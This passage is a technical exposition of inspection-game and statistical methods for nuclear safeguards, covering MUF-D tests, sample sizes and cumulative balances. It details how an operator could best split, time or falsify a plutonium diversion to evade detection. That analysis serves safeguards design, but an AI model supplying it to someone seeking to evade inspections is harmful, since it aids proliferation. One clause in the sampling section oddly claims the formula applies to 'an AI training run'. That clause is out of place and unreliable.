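The detection probability is close to 50% in every row because, with these payoffs, the operator stops diverting only when the odds of being caught are about even. When the balance is precise, the inspector can achieve those odds with few false alarms. In the bottom row, the threshold is negative, so the inspector would raise an alarm even when the accounts balanced perfectly, and would stay quiet only if the plant appeared to have gained at least 2.3 kg.

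An inspector with no measurements could do nearly as well. Avenhaus and Zamir also solve this case, in which the inspector raises an alarm at random. With the same payoffs, the alarm probability is 1/(1 + b − h), or 56%, and the diversion probability q is e/(1 + e − a), again 29%. The weighing and chemical analysis at the large plant therefore lower the false alarm probability by about four percentage points and do not change the diversion probability.

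No inspectorate would accept a false alarm every second year. If the inspector of the large plant keeps α at 5%, the detection probability is the 6% given at the start of this section, and the operator expects to gain 0.88 by diverting. To make honesty the better choice, the penalty b would have to be at least 15.5 times the gain from an undetected diversion. With α at the IAEA's usual 1%, it would have to be about 76 times the gain. For the plant with σ = 4 kg, the required multiples are 0.6 with α at 5% and 1.7 with α at 1%. The calculation leaves a definite political question, which is whether a state expects to lose 15 times what a bomb's worth of plutonium is worth to it.

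Some of the payoffs have counterintuitive effects. The equation for α contains only the operator's payoffs, b and h, so an inspector who minds false alarms more does not raise fewer of them. Instead, the operator diverts more often. The operator also diverts more often if a discovered diversion becomes more embarrassing for the inspector. Raising a from 0.5 to 0.8 at the plant with σ = 4 kg leaves α at 2.3% but increases q from 5% to 12%. A heavier penalty for the operator mostly helps the inspector. Doubling b to 2 cuts false alarms from 2.3% to 0.8% and q from 5% to 2%, but the detection probability also falls from 50% to 33%, because a smaller risk is enough to deter the operator.

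### Announcing the test in advance

Every equilibrium so far has included some chance of diversion. That chance can fall to zero if the inspector announces the test in advance and is bound to carry it out, which game theorists call *inspector leadership*. Heinrich von Stackelberg analysed leadership between competing firms in 1934, and Michael Maschler applied it to inspections in 1966. Avenhaus and colleagues consider it a natural fit for inspection. An inspector can publish its procedures and follow them, whereas an operator can hardly announce that it will break the agreement with a probability of 5%.

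Suppose the inspector announces a false alarm probability α, and with it a threshold. The operator compares the payoffs from diverting and staying honest, and diverts if α is below the equilibrium value, which is 2.3% for the plant with σ = 4 kg. The inspector's payoff therefore jumps at 2.3%, because the expected loss falls from about 0.75 just below that value, where the operator is certain to divert, to 0.2 × 0.023, or less than 0.005, just above it, where the inspector loses only from false alarms. Raising α further would only add false alarms. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, draws this payoff curve and concludes that the inspector chooses α exactly at the jump and the operator behaves legally.

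The test and the operator's expected payoff are thus unchanged, but q drops from 5% to zero and the inspector's expected loss drops from 0.043 to 0.005.

When α is exactly 2.3%, the operator is indifferent between diverting and complying. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) explains why the operator still complies in equilibrium. If it diverted when indifferent, the inspector could announce a slightly stricter test and make honesty strictly better for the operator, with almost no loss to itself. Because the inspector would gain from this change, diverting when indifferent cannot be part of an equilibrium. Avenhaus and Zamir recommend using the slightly stricter test in practice. With α at 2.5%, the operator expects to lose 0.03 by diverting and 0.005 by staying honest, so it has a small incentive to comply.

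Leadership helps only because false alarms hurt both sides. Avenhaus and Krieger point out that announcing a strategy changes nothing in a zero-sum game, since each side can already guarantee itself the best result it can expect. An announcement also usually makes no difference when the inspector can miss a diversion but never raises a false alarm. In Avenhaus's version of that case, the operator complies without any announcement if β is below b/(1 + b), which is the earlier condition without false alarms.

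False alarms also make the commitment hard to keep. Once the announcement has deterred diversion, the inspector knows that any alarm will be false, and ignoring it would save both sides trouble. But if the operator expects the inspector to ignore alarms, the announcement no longer deters, and diversion becomes attractive again. So something outside the game, such as a treaty or a fixed public procedure, has to bind the inspector. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, write that various international safeguards systems do use the leadership principle. They derive the same equation for α for a series of inspections, provided that the timing of detection does not affect the payoffs. They assume that the inspector keeps its commitment but do not explain what makes it do so.

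Even a binding announcement may not deter every violation if the operator can count the inspections. Von Stengel studies an inspector who has fewer inspections than periods and commits to a random schedule, using a device such as a roulette wheel whose odds the operator can verify. In the simplest case, there are two periods, one inspection that never errs, and an operator who can violate the agreement once, gaining 1 if undetected and losing 1 if caught. The inspector's best commitment is to inspect in the first period with probability 1/3. An operator who violates in the first period then expects 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. An operator who waits also expects 1/3, because with probability 1/3 the inspector has used up the inspection and the second period is free. Under this commitment, the operator waits and violates only if the inspection has been used, so a violation occurs one time in three and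 is never caught. Regular stocktakings avoid this particular problem because the inspector closes the balance every period and has no last inspection to use up.

### Whether the game fits real operators and inspectors

Avenhaus reports frequent complaints from officials and political scientists that modellers always assume a state might cheat, even though it has ratified the agreement. He replies that inspections would be pointless without this assumption, and that showing honesty is an equilibrium requires working out what would happen if the state departed from it. Avenhaus and Krieger add Grümm's 1983 comparison with airport security, which treats every handbag as though it might contain something forbidden without suspecting any particular passenger. The comparison seems right, because assuming that a state could divert does not accuse it of doing so, but readers can easily take a calculated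 q of 29% as an accusation.

#### Do both sides know the payoffs?

The equation for α requires the inspector to know what a diversion is worth to the operator and how much the penalty would hurt. The operator has an incentive to misrepresent both. Avenhaus and Krieger accept that one can often estimate the payoffs only roughly. Errors in these estimates can change α considerably. At the plant with σ = 4 kg, α should be 2.3% if b is 1, but 6.1% if b is 0.5 and 0.8% if b is 2.

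Modellers respond in part by separating the quantities that depend on the payoffs from those that do not. The best test for a given α depends only on the measurement errors. Avenhaus and Krieger call such quantities technical parameters, as opposed to the political parameters needed to analyse deterrence. An inspector unsure about b can also choose the highest α in the plausible range and accept more false alarms. This is tolerable at the small plant, where α rises from 2.3% to 6.1%, but less so at the large one, where α is already 51% for b = 1 and would be 73% for b = 0.5.

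Avenhaus classes his arms control game as a conceptual model, meant to give insight into the inspection problem, rather than an operational one, which would advise an inspector how much effort to spend. On that view, it makes sense to use the equations to work backwards from the α that inspectors already use to the penalty it implies, as with the penalties of 15.5 and 76 above.

#### Do states randomise?

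A government seems unlikely to decide at random whether to steal plutonium. It would also have no particular reason to divert with a probability of exactly 5%, since diverting and not diverting are worth the same to it in equilibrium. The probability q takes that value because it gives the inspector no reason to change its own choice. Alternatively, q could represent the inspector's uncertainty about what the operator has already decided. This is more plausible, but it does not explain why the uncertainty should settle at 5%.

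Leadership largely removes this difficulty. The operator complies and the inspector uses a fixed threshold, so neither needs to randomise, and the only randomness comes from measurement errors. The argument requires only that the operator can compare two expected payoffs.

Avenhaus's example of ticket inspections on Munich's public transport is a rare case where the randomised version can be checked against real figures. In equilibrium, the chance of an inspection equals the fare divided by the fine, and enough passengers travel without a ticket for the fines to cover the cost of the inspections exactly. Munich's inspection rate roughly fitted the first prediction, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that the fines brought in only about half of what the inspectors cost. Avenhaus suspects that habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors in time, and that the inspectors did not allow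 enough for differences between passengers and times of day. The model also leaves out passengers who pay because they think they should, and their presence would produce the same shortfall. A large group of passengers should fit an equilibrium in probabilities better than a single state would, so the mismatch is a reason not to take values of q literally.

#### What happens after an alarm?

An IAEA alarm starts an investigation and does not establish guilt, and the game treats alarms similarly. Avenhaus and Zamir make the payoffs after an alarm depend on what the operator really did, which, as they note, implies that someone checks and finds out. Avenhaus and Krieger likewise assume that every false alarm is cleared up unambiguously, with a fixed loss to each side, after which inspections continue. The payoff h therefore represents the loss from an investigation, not from a wrongful conviction,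 so it can be much smaller than b.

Real investigations are less reliable. The one at Tokai took years and still left 59 kg unexplained. If an investigation uncovers a real diversion only three times in four, and otherwise the operator keeps the material and suffers only what it would from a false alarm, then with the payoffs used above a diverting operator loses 0.55 on average from an alarm instead of 1. At the plant with σ = 4 kg, the inspector has to raise α from 2.3% to 5.4% to compensate. If the investigation succeeds only half the time, the diverting operator loses just 0.1 from an alarm, less than the 0.2 an honest one loses, and no threshold makes honesty the better choice. In this example, deterrence depends more on how well the inspector can follow up an alarm than on exactly where it sets the threshold.

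The incentives change again if the inspector must reach a verdict. *Reasonable Doubt and Beyond* (Liu, 2018) studies a game in which the inspector must convict or acquit on evidence that the inspected party has tried to conceal. In equilibrium, an inspector who cares more about convicting the guilty and less about sparing the innocent may demand stronger evidence, and so acquit more of the guilty as well as more of the innocent.

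Avenhaus and Krieger concede that they know of no real application for some inspection games, and that serious applications of game theory are still rare. Avenhaus and Canty (1996), in *Compliance Quantified*, defend mathematical models of verification because people need to regard the process as impartial as well as effective. If the inspector derives the false-alarm probability α from stated assumptions, an accused state has something specific to dispute, which it would not have if the inspector simply found its accounts suspicious.

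## Falsified records and the inspector's own measurements

In the game above, the operator keeps accurate records, so the whole loss μ shows up in MUF. An operator that falsifies its records can leave part of the loss, μ₁, in MUF as unexplained and hide the rest, μ₂, by misreporting a flow or a stock. The expected value of MUF is then only μ₁.

*Material Accountability and Its Verification* (Avenhaus and Nakicenovic, 1975) distinguishes the two parts by how the operator hopes to avoid detection. The operator hopes that measurement errors in the balance will hide the loss of μ₁. For μ₂, it hopes that the inspector will measure too imprecisely, or check too few items, to notice the false entries.

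### The D statistic

To find false entries, the inspector measures some of the material again. Items of the same kind, such as cans of powder, form a class. The inspector picks n of the N items in a class at random and subtracts its own measurement of each from the operator's recorded value. The average difference times N estimates how much the records overstate the amount of material in the class. If the inspector checks 20 of 200 cans and measures an average of 0.03 kg less per can than recorded, the estimate is 6 kg.

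The *D statistic* adds up these estimates with the signs they have in MUF, which are plus for opening stock and receipts and minus for shipments and closing stock:

D = Σ ± (N/n) × Σ (operator's value − inspector's value)

The first sum runs over the classes and the second over the n items checked in each. An overstated closing stock makes D negative, and so does an understated delivery. The average values are therefore

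MUF: μ₁  D: −μ₂  MUF − D: μ₁ + μ₂ = μ.

If the inspector measured every item, the operator's figures would cancel out of MUF−D and leave a balance based only on the inspector's measurements, so it would not matter which entries the operator had falsified. When the inspector checks only a sample, MUF−D is an estimate of that balance.

In its manual of statistical methods for inspectors, the IAEA (1982) illustrates this with a plant that should have 1,000 units in opening stock, 500 in receipts, 800 in shipments and 700 in closing stock. The operator takes 100 units. Ignoring measurement errors, and with every item checked, the results are:

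| What the operator reports | MUF | D | MUF−D |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true closing stock of 600 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| A closing stock of 700 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Shipments overstated by 20 and closing stock by 30 | 50 | −50 | 100 |
| Opening stock understated by 100 and closing stock by 40 | 40 | −60 | 100 |

In the last row, the operator understates both stocks so that an inspector who notices a difference may blame a scale that always reads low.

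### How far MUF−D can stray from the true loss

The operator's measurement errors enter both MUF and D, so the two statistics are correlated. Take one class of N items. Let S be the operator's systematic error per item and R its random error, both in kilograms, and let S′ and R′ be the inspector's. The class adds N × S and the sum of N random errors to MUF, with variance

N² var(S) + N var(R).

It adds N × (S − S′) and N/n times the sum of n differences R − R′ to D, with variance

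N² [var(S) + var(S′)] + (N²/n) [var(R) + var(R′)].

The error N × S appears in both and contributes N² var(S) to the covariance. The random errors of the n checked items appear once in MUF and N/n times in D, which contributes n × (N/n) × var(R) = N var(R). The covariance of MUF and D is therefore exactly the variance of MUF. Since the variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance,

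var(MUF−D) = var(D) − var(MUF).

This holds for the whole plant if the inspector samples every class. One variance is subtracted from the other because D contains the operator's errors as well as the inspector's, and subtracting D from MUF removes most of the operator's errors, including all the systematic ones. *Verification of Nuclear Material Balances* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Neu, 1980) describes this as an important advantage, because an operator might exaggerate its systematic errors to make a large MUF look harmless, and the inspector could hardly disprove the figure.

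If the operator and inspector share some systematic errors, for example because they use the same sampling equipment, those errors cancel in D but remain in MUF−D. If V₀ is the variance these errors contribute to MUF, the variance of MUF−D is var(D) − var(MUF) + 2V₀. The IAEA gives one example without shared errors and one with them. At a plant making low-enriched uranium fuel, V₀ is zero and the standard deviations are 212 kg for MUF, 293 kg for D and 202 kg for MUF−D, so MUF−D is slightly more precise than the operator's MUF. At a plant making fuel from mixed plutonium and uranium, V₀ is 2.2 kg² and the standard deviations for plutonium are 3.3 kg for MUF, 5.2 kg for D and 4.6 kg for MUF−D.

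Suppose that D has a standard deviation of 5 kg at the small plutonium plant from the first section, where MUF has a standard deviation of 3 kg. The variance of MUF−D is then 25 − 9 = 16 kg², so its standard deviation is 4 kg. The operator takes 8 kg and overstates the closing stock by 8 kg, which keeps MUF at 1.8 kg. The inspector's sample gives D = −7.4 kg. With a false alarm probability of 5% for each statistic, an alarm requires MUF above 4.9 kg, D below −8.2 kg or MUF−D above 6.6 kg. Neither MUF nor D causes an alarm, but MUF−D does, at 9.2 kg.

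### Which test to use

The agreed procedure in international safeguards uses two tests, as Avenhaus (1981), in *Nuclear Material Accountancy and Data verification (The MUF-D-Problem)*, describes it. The inspector first tests D. If D shows no significant difference, the inspector accepts the operator's data and tests MUF. To keep the overall false alarm probability at 5%, each test can have an α of only about 2.5%. For a theft of 8 kg from the plant above, the chances of detection are:

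| Left in MUF | Hidden by falsification | MUF test alone | Separate tests on D and MUF | MUF−D test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 kg | 0 kg | 85% | 78% | 64% |
| 2 kg | 6 kg | 16% | 32% | 64% |
| 0 kg | 8 kg | 5% | 38% | 64% |

MUF−D gives the same protection however the operator splits the diversion between μ₁ and μ₂, but an operator facing separate tests of MUF and D can choose the split that suits it. Avenhaus and Nakicenovic found that in the operator's best split, μ₁ is roughly as many standard deviations of MUF as μ₂ is of D.

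There is also a simple reason why no test can offer a better guarantee than MUF−D when the instruments are independent. MUF and MUF−D are then uncorrelated, so the inspector has two separate pieces of evidence. MUF averages μ₁ and MUF−D averages μ. By hiding everything, the operator can make the first piece worthless, and the inspector then does best to rely on the second alone. Against that test, every way of splitting the theft has the same chance of detection. The guaranteed detection probability is

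1 − β = Φ(μ/√(var(D) − var(MUF)) − U(1 − α)).

The inspector still needs MUF to compute MUF−D. If the inspector tested only D, an operator could leave the entire loss in MUF and face no higher chance of an alarm than an honest operator would.

The 1980 study applies these tests to the NUKEM plant near Hanau in West Germany, which made reactor fuel from highly enriched uranium. Between October 1977 and April 1978, its stock of uranium-235 rose from 1,334.5 kg to 1,447.5 kg, and the accounts, which the study had slightly adjusted, balanced exactly. The variances were 8.33 kg² for MUF and 52.6 kg² for D, so the standard deviation of MUF−D was 6.7 kg. At α = 5%, the formula gives a 98% chance of detecting a theft of 25 kg, one significant quantity, but only a 19% chance for 5 kg. If the operator left those 5 kg in MUF, separate tests would have about a 43% chance of detecting the theft.

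MUF−D has a higher detection probability than separate tests when the operator has hidden the theft as well as it can. For some other thefts, Avenhaus and colleagues show in the 1980 study that separate tests can do better if var(D) is more than twice var(MUF), which means that the inspector's balance is less precise than the operator's. At NUKEM, var(D) was more than six times var(MUF). The IAEA's manual therefore overstates the advantage of MUF−D when it says that a higher detection probability has been shown in general.

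A *likelihood ratio test* is meant to work well against both kinds of theft. The version in the previous section compared two definite hypotheses, but here the inspector does not know how the operator has split the loss. In *The Use of (D,MUF) and Maximum-Likelihood Methods for Detecting Falsification and Diversion* (1982), a comparison from Los Alamos and Karlsruhe, Goldman and Beedgen therefore look for the combination of non-negative loss and non-negative falsification that best fits the observed MUF and D. The inspector raises an alarm if this combination fits much better than zero loss and zero falsification.

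In one of Goldman and Beedgen's examples, MUF is 1 kg and MUF−D is 3 kg, each with a standard deviation of 1 kg. The likelihood ratio test rejects these figures, although the separate tests accept them. In another example, MUF is 3 kg but MUF−D is −3 kg. The separate tests raise an alarm, but the likelihood ratio test doesn't because the inspector's measurements point to a surplus. Goldman and Beedgen think this case may deserve some concern, though probably less than the first.

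They also calculated detection probabilities for an operator's balance with a standard deviation of 1 kg. The last column of this table adds MUF−D, calculated from the formula above:

| Standard deviation of MUF−D | Total theft | Falsified part | Separate tests | Likelihood ratio test | MUF−D test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 3 kg | 0 kg | 85% | 99% | 91% |
| 1 kg | 3 kg | 2 kg | 38% | 88% | 91% |
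| 1 kg | 3 kg | 3 kg | 62% | 85% | 91% |
| 4 kg | 4 kg | 1 kg | 75% | 86% | 26% |
| 4 kg | 4 kg | 3 kg | 22% | 29% | 26% |
| 4 kg | 4 kg | 4 kg | 23% | 18% | 26% |

The 38% is probably a little low. In this model an error that raises MUF also raises D, so the two tests rarely duplicate each other's alarms. Allowing for that gives about 46%, and the likelihood ratio test still does clearly better. Goldman and Beedgen conclude that it gives far better protection than separate tests. This is true in most of their cases but not in the last row, where the inspector measures poorly and the operator hides everything. There the separate tests do slightly better than the likelihood ratio test, and MUF−D does best.

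The choice between MUF−D and the likelihood ratio test therefore depends on how clever the inspector expects the operator to be. If the operator hides everything, the likelihood ratio test's detection probability is 6 to 8 percentage points lower than MUF−D's in these examples. But when the inspector's own balance is imprecise, the likelihood ratio test is far more likely than MUF−D to detect a theft that the operator leaves mostly in MUF.

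Separate tests have practical advantages that don't appear in such tables. Avenhaus and Nakicenovic point out that separate tests let an inspector see at once whether an alarm comes from the records or from the balance. The 1980 study adds that operators sometimes test MUF for their own purposes. If the inspector then tests MUF−D, the two sides may publish contradictory conclusions about the same period.

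### When falsification makes D less reliable

Most of these detection probabilities assume that D is normally distributed and has the same variance with and without falsification. That would be true if the operator changed every record in a class by the same amount, which the 1980 study itself calls highly artificial. If the operator falsifies only some records, D also depends on how many of them the inspector happens to sample.

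Suppose a store has 1,000 containers that should each hold 0.8 kg of plutonium. The operator has emptied 10 of them, taking 8 kg, and still reports them as full. The inspector checks 50 containers. There is a 60% chance that the sample includes none of the empty ones, in which case D contains no trace of the theft. There is a 32% chance that it includes exactly one, which becomes an apparent loss of 16 kg when scaled up by 1,000/50. The theft adds 8 kg to D on average, but in any one inspection it adds either nothing or at least 16 kg.

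With r falsified records, each overstated by δ, the sampling adds

δ² × r × (N − r) × (1/n − 1/N)

to the variance of D. Here that is 120 kg². If measurement errors alone give MUF−D a standard deviation of 4 kg, the normal formula predicts a 64% chance of detection. The real chance is about 43%, because the inspector usually has to find an empty container to raise an alarm.

*Notes on the MUF-D statistic* (1987), from Los Alamos, warns that falsification increases the standard deviations of D and MUF−D, and that under some conditions their distributions are far from normal. An inspectorate that plans with the standard deviations for honest records may calculate detection probabilities that are "far too optimistic".

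In the NUKEM example, if the inspector has only 66 minutes for its measurements and the operator hides 25 kg in a few items, the standard deviation of D rises from 6.6 kg to 36 kg. At α = 5%, the detection probability for MUF−D is 99% if calculated with 6.6 kg and 66% if calculated with 36 kg, and even the 66% assumes a normal distribution. With about 34 hours of measurements, the standard deviation rises only from 6.4 kg to 10.1 kg, and the detection probability is about 95%.

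### Many records by a little, or a few by a lot

An operator can exploit this effect. Avenhaus, Beedgen and Goeres (1983), in *Sampling for the Verification of Materials Balances*, compare changing every record slightly with changing some records by much more. They find that the operator's better choice depends on whether the detection probability is above or below 50%.

The reason is that a wider spread pulls the detection probability towards 50%. If the hidden amount is above the alarm threshold, the inspector will probably detect it, and extra spread gives the operator a better chance of a lucky sample, so the operator should change a few records by a lot. If the hidden amount is below the threshold, the operator does better with a predictable D, so it should change all the records a little and let measurement errors cover the difference. This also explains a strange result in the 1975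 and 1980 studies, where less inspection sometimes raised the calculated probability of detection. It happened only for small thefts, where the operator does better with a narrow spread.

Safeguards aim for detection probabilities well above 50%, so the inspector has to plan mainly for a few large falsifications. To detect these, the inspector can ignore averages and look for a single false record.

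### How many items to check

Suppose r of N items are falsified and the inspector recognises any falsified item it checks. With n items in the sample, the chance of missing all r is

β = (1 − n/N) × (1 − n/(N−1)) × … × (1 − n/(N−r+1)).

If r is small compared with N, all the factors are close to 1 − n/N, so β ≈ (1 − n/N)^r. Solving for n gives

n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/r)).

With N = 1,000, r = 10 and β = 0.05, β^(1/r) is 0.741 and n is about 259 (the exact answer is 258). The inspector has to check about a quarter of the store to be 95% sure of finding at least one of the ten empty containers. The formula depends on the number of records, not on kilograms of material, so it applies equally well to stored segments of an AI training run.

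The inspector does not know r, but it can calculate the smallest r that would hide the amount it is looking for by dividing that amount by the contents of one item. The IAEA's manual gives two examples with β = 0.05. To hide 1,500 kg of uranium missing from 12,000 containers of 20 kg each, the operator must falsify at least 75 of them, so checking 470 is enough. To detect 8 kg of plutonium missing from 360 cans of 0.375 kg each, the inspector has to check 48 of them.

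Spreading the theft over several classes does not help the operator, even though each class then contains fewer false records than the inspector planned for. If the sample in every class follows the formula, and the operator takes a share w of the total from one class, the inspector misses the theft there with probability β^w. The shares add up to 1, so multiplying the probabilities for all classes gives β again. The IAEA notes that a game-theoretic calculation, in which the operator chooses its split and the inspector chooses its samples, gives almost the same numbers, for example 479 containers instead of 470.

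The formula seems to favour the inspector if the operator uses smaller falsifications, because it then needs more of them. But the inspector also has to recognise them. For planning, the IAEA's manual suggests counting on an instrument to reveal a discrepancy only if it is at least four times the standard deviation of the comparison. For the store of 1,000 containers and a theft of 8 kg, this means:

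| Items falsified | Missing from each | Items to check for 95% detection | Largest acceptable measurement error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 kg (all of it) | 259 | 25% |
| 20 | 0.4 kg (half) | 140 | 12.5% |
| 100 | 0.08 kg (a tenth) | 30 | 2.5% |
| 200 | 0.04 kg (a twentieth) | 15 | 1.25% |

The inspector doesn't know which row the operator has chosen, so it needs a large sample for the first row and precise instruments for the last. Measuring 259 containers precisely would be expensive, so the manual's solution is a quick test on many items and a precise one on fewer. Tipping a container to feel its weight may show that more than half the contents are gone. If the quick test reveals any loss above 20%, the operator's best reply is to take just under 20% from about 50 containers, and the inspector can counter this by measuring 59 precisely.

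If the operator takes 1%, or 8 g, from each of the 1,000 containers, hardly any single measurement will show it. The inspector then has to rely on D, which averages over the sample. But an instrument with a systematic error of 0.5% misstates an 800 kg store by 4 kg, however many containers the inspector checks. The 1983 study gives a systematic error of 2% for the neutron device used on pure uranium metal at NUKEM and 0.05% for chemical analysis. For the 109 kg of uranium-235 that the plant held as metal, these errors come to 2.2 kg and 54 g.

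### What data verification presupposes

All of this assumes that the inspector's measurements are independent of the operator's. If both use a scale that the operator has adjusted to read high, both will record the same wrong weight and D will be zero. Separate instruments are not enough if the operator controls what goes into them. Avenhaus and Nakicenovic describe an operator at a reprocessing plant who dilutes samples of the incoming solution so that less plutonium seems to arrive. An inspector who analyses the same diluted sample in its own laboratory will confirm the false figure. Their calculation excludes this by assuming that the plant uses tamper-proof automatic equipment to take samples and measure volumes and weights, which someone would have to verify at a real plant.

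The operator must also be unable to predict the sample. If it knows which 259 containers the inspector will check, it can empty ten of the other 741 and the detection probability falls to zero. Preventing this is fairly easy during a stocktaking, because the plant stops and the inspector can choose from every item. It is harder for flows, because batches arrive and leave one after another and the inspector has to decide whether to check each before seeing the next. According to the 1980 study, the theory for an operator that also decides batch by batch was still unsatisfactory when there were several classes of material. The study assumed that the inspector at NUKEM would watch the operator weigh and analyse these batches instead of measuring them independently.

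The operator must also commit to its records before the inspector draws the sample. Otherwise it could wait to see which items the inspector chooses, then correct those entries and leave the others false. For the same reason, the operator must not be able to refill an empty container between the draw and the check.

The inspector can only remeasure material it can access. If the operator removes plutonium before the opening stocktaking and never lists it, the records match what is there and MUF−D is zero on average. The IAEA's manual therefore also recommends comparing shippers' records with receivers' records, since the shipper may have recorded a delivery that the receiver left out. An operator can also keep the falsification in each period too small to notice, and *International safeguards for a MOX facility* (1989) extends MUF−D to a sequence of balances for that case.

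## Diversion spread over several balance periods

An operator that wants 8 kg of plutonium can take it in small amounts over several balance periods. Each amount is then much harder to detect than the full 8 kg. But the diversion slightly raises the MUF in each of those periods, and the inspector has to decide how to combine the MUFs. We assume for now that the operator has not falsified its records.

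### Why successive balances are correlated

Write I₀, I₁, I₂ and so on for the successive stocktakings and F₁, F₂ and so on for the net flows between them. The balance for period i is then

MUFᵢ = Iᵢ₋₁ + Fᵢ − Iᵢ.

The operator measures each intermediate stock once and uses the figure as the closing stock of one period and the opening stock of the next. If its measurement of I₁ is 2 kg too high, MUF₁ will be 2 kg too low and MUF₂ 2 kg too high. If measurement errors are independent, the covariance of MUF₁ and MUF₂ is therefore −var(I₁), and MUFs from non-adjacent periods are uncorrelated.

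Over three periods, the sum is

(I₀ + F₁ − I₁) + (I₁ + F₂ − I₂) + (I₂ + F₃ − I₃) = I₀ + F₁ + F₂ + F₃ − I₃.

The intermediate stocks I₁ and I₂ cancel, along with their errors. The sum, called *CUMUF* (cumulative MUF), equals the single MUF that the inspector would have calculated without the intermediate stocktakings.

In the small plutonium plant from the first section, where σ is 3 kg, the standard deviation is 2 kg for each stocktaking and 1 kg for the year's net flow. Suppose the operator divides the year into three equal periods, each with a third of the flow variance. Each MUF then has a variance of 4 + 0.33 + 4 = 8.33 kg², and neighbouring MUFs have a covariance of −4 kg². The three variances add up to 25 kg². Each of the two covariances counts twice in the variance of the sum, so together they reduce it by 16 kg² to 9 kg², the same as for the annual balance.

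Systematic errors have the opposite effect, because an instrument that reads high in one period usually reads high in the next. *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg, 1985) models a reprocessing plant that handles 10 tonnes of plutonium a year and closes a balance every five working days. In the model, the correlation is +0.13 between neighbouring MUFs and +0.41 between all other pairs. The standard deviation of MUF is 4 kg for one balance but 154 kg for the sum of 60. If the operator recalibrated its instruments after every balance, the standard deviation of the sum would fall to about 21 kg.

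### The best plan and the best test

The operator now chooses how much to take in each period, and the inspector chooses how to test the whole series of MUFs. Avenhaus solved this game in 1986 for normally distributed errors, assuming that the total diversion is fixed at one significant quantity, that the inspector decides only at the end, and that both sides care only whether the inspector detects the diversion by then. Avenhaus and Zamir restate the solution.

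Let Σ be the *covariance matrix*, a square table with the variances of the MUFs on its diagonal and their covariances elsewhere. Let 1 stand for a column of ones and 1′ for the same ones written as a row. Then Σ1 is the column of row sums of Σ, and 1′Σ1 is the sum of all its entries, which is the variance of CUMUF. The operator's best plan m, which lists the share of the material to take in each period, is

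m = Σ1/(1′Σ1).

The inspector's best test raises an alarm if CUMUF exceeds √(1′Σ1) × U(1 − α). With the significant quantity as the unit of mass, the detection probability is

1 − β = Φ(1/√(1′Σ1) − U(1 − α)).

In the three-period plant, the operator diverts 8 kg in total, split in proportion to the row sums of 4.33, 0.33 and 4.33. This means taking 3.85 kg in the first period, 0.30 kg in the second and 3.85 kg in the third. The detection probability is 85%, the same as for one annual balance.

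The proof shows that neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. If the inspector knew the plan m, the best test, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, would use a weighted sum of the MUFs with weights Σ⁻¹m. Substituting m = Σ1/(1′Σ1) cancels Σ and makes the weights equal, so the best test uses the plain sum. That test's detection probability depends only on the total theft, so no other plan helps the operator. No other test can guarantee a higher detection probability, because none can beat the sum against this plan.

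The plan works because it imitates measurement error. If measurement error alone produced a CUMUF of 8 kg, the three MUFs would on average be 3.85, 0.30 and 3.85 kg, because most of the error in the sum comes from the first and last stocktakings, while the errors in between cancel. An inspector who knows the CUMUF therefore can't use the individual MUFs to help tell whether the 8 kg is error or diversion.

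This table compares three plans for taking 8 kg, with an overall false alarm probability of 5%:

| Amounts taken in the three periods | Test on the sum | Separate tests on the three MUFs | Best test if the inspector knew the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.85, 0.30 and 3.85 kg | 85% | 40% | 85% |
| 2.67 kg each time | 85% | 33% | 87% |
| 8 kg in the middle period | 85% | 76% | 98% |

Separate tests for each period do badly when the operator spreads the theft over several periods. The last column gives the detection probability the inspector could reach if they knew the timing of the theft in advance. Knowing the timing gives a large advantage only for the sudden theft.

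If a row sum of Σ is negative, the formula gives a negative diversion for that period, meaning that the operator puts material back. For two periods with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, this happens in the first period when ρ is below −σ₁/σ₂, which requires the first balance to be much more precise than the second. Avenhaus and Zamir do not allow negative diversions, so the operator takes nothing in the first period and everything in the second. The inspector then tests MUF₂ − ρ(σ₂/σ₁) × MUF₁, using the precise first balance to correct the second.

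This cannot happen when measurement errors are independent, because no row sum can then be negative. The row sum for a middle period is the variance of its net flow. For the first and last periods, it is the variance of the net flow plus the variance of one stocktaking.

The theorem implies that if the goal is to detect a loss within three months, closing the balance every month does not raise the detection probability that the inspector can guarantee. Dividing the plant into smaller balance areas doesn't raise it either. Sandia National Laboratories credits these results to Avenhaus and Jaech, who considered only random errors. Burr and Hamada later reached the same conclusion with systematic errors included.

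The intermediate stocktakings still provide information about when and where a loss occurred. An operator who knows the covariance matrix can time the diversion so that this information does not help detect it, but a careless or hurried operator may not. The result also assumes that stocktaking does not change the instruments. If the operator recalibrates them at each stocktaking, the variance of the sum may fall a great deal, as in the 10-tonne plant.

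### When early detection matters

The theorem leaves out how soon the inspector detects a theft. Avenhaus and Zamir therefore include detection time in a game with two periods. The operator first takes a share m of the significant quantity. Both sides see MUF₁, and the inspector either raises an alarm, which ends the game, or waits. If the inspector waits, the operator takes the rest or stops. The inspector then sees MUF₂ and makes a final decision on whether to raise an alarm.

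As in the static game, an undetected diversion of the full amount is worth 1 to the operator and −1 to the inspector, and an incomplete one is worth nothing. But after any alarm, justified or not, the operator now loses b and the inspector loses a. The inspector also loses d × m for the material taken early, unless it raises the alarm after the first period.

If d is zero and the operator has to complete any diversion it starts, the solution is the CUMUF test again, and the inspector never raises an alarm at the end of the first period. If d is positive, the inspector raises an alarm at that point if MUF₁ exceeds a threshold. Otherwise it waits for the second period, and the higher MUF₁ was, the lower the MUF₂ that triggers an alarm.

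Avenhaus and Zamir could solve the equations only numerically. They looked for an equilibrium in which the operator either stays honest or follows a single diversion plan, and conjectured that equilibria generally have this form. In this equilibrium, the operator never uses its option to stop halfway, because any MUF₁ high enough to deter it from continuing has already caused an alarm.

The following results are for a = 0.8, d = 0.05 and a correlation of −0.6 between the two MUFs:

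| Penalty b | Diversion probability q | Share taken first, m | False alarm probability | Non-detection probability β | Probability of an undetected diversion, q × β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
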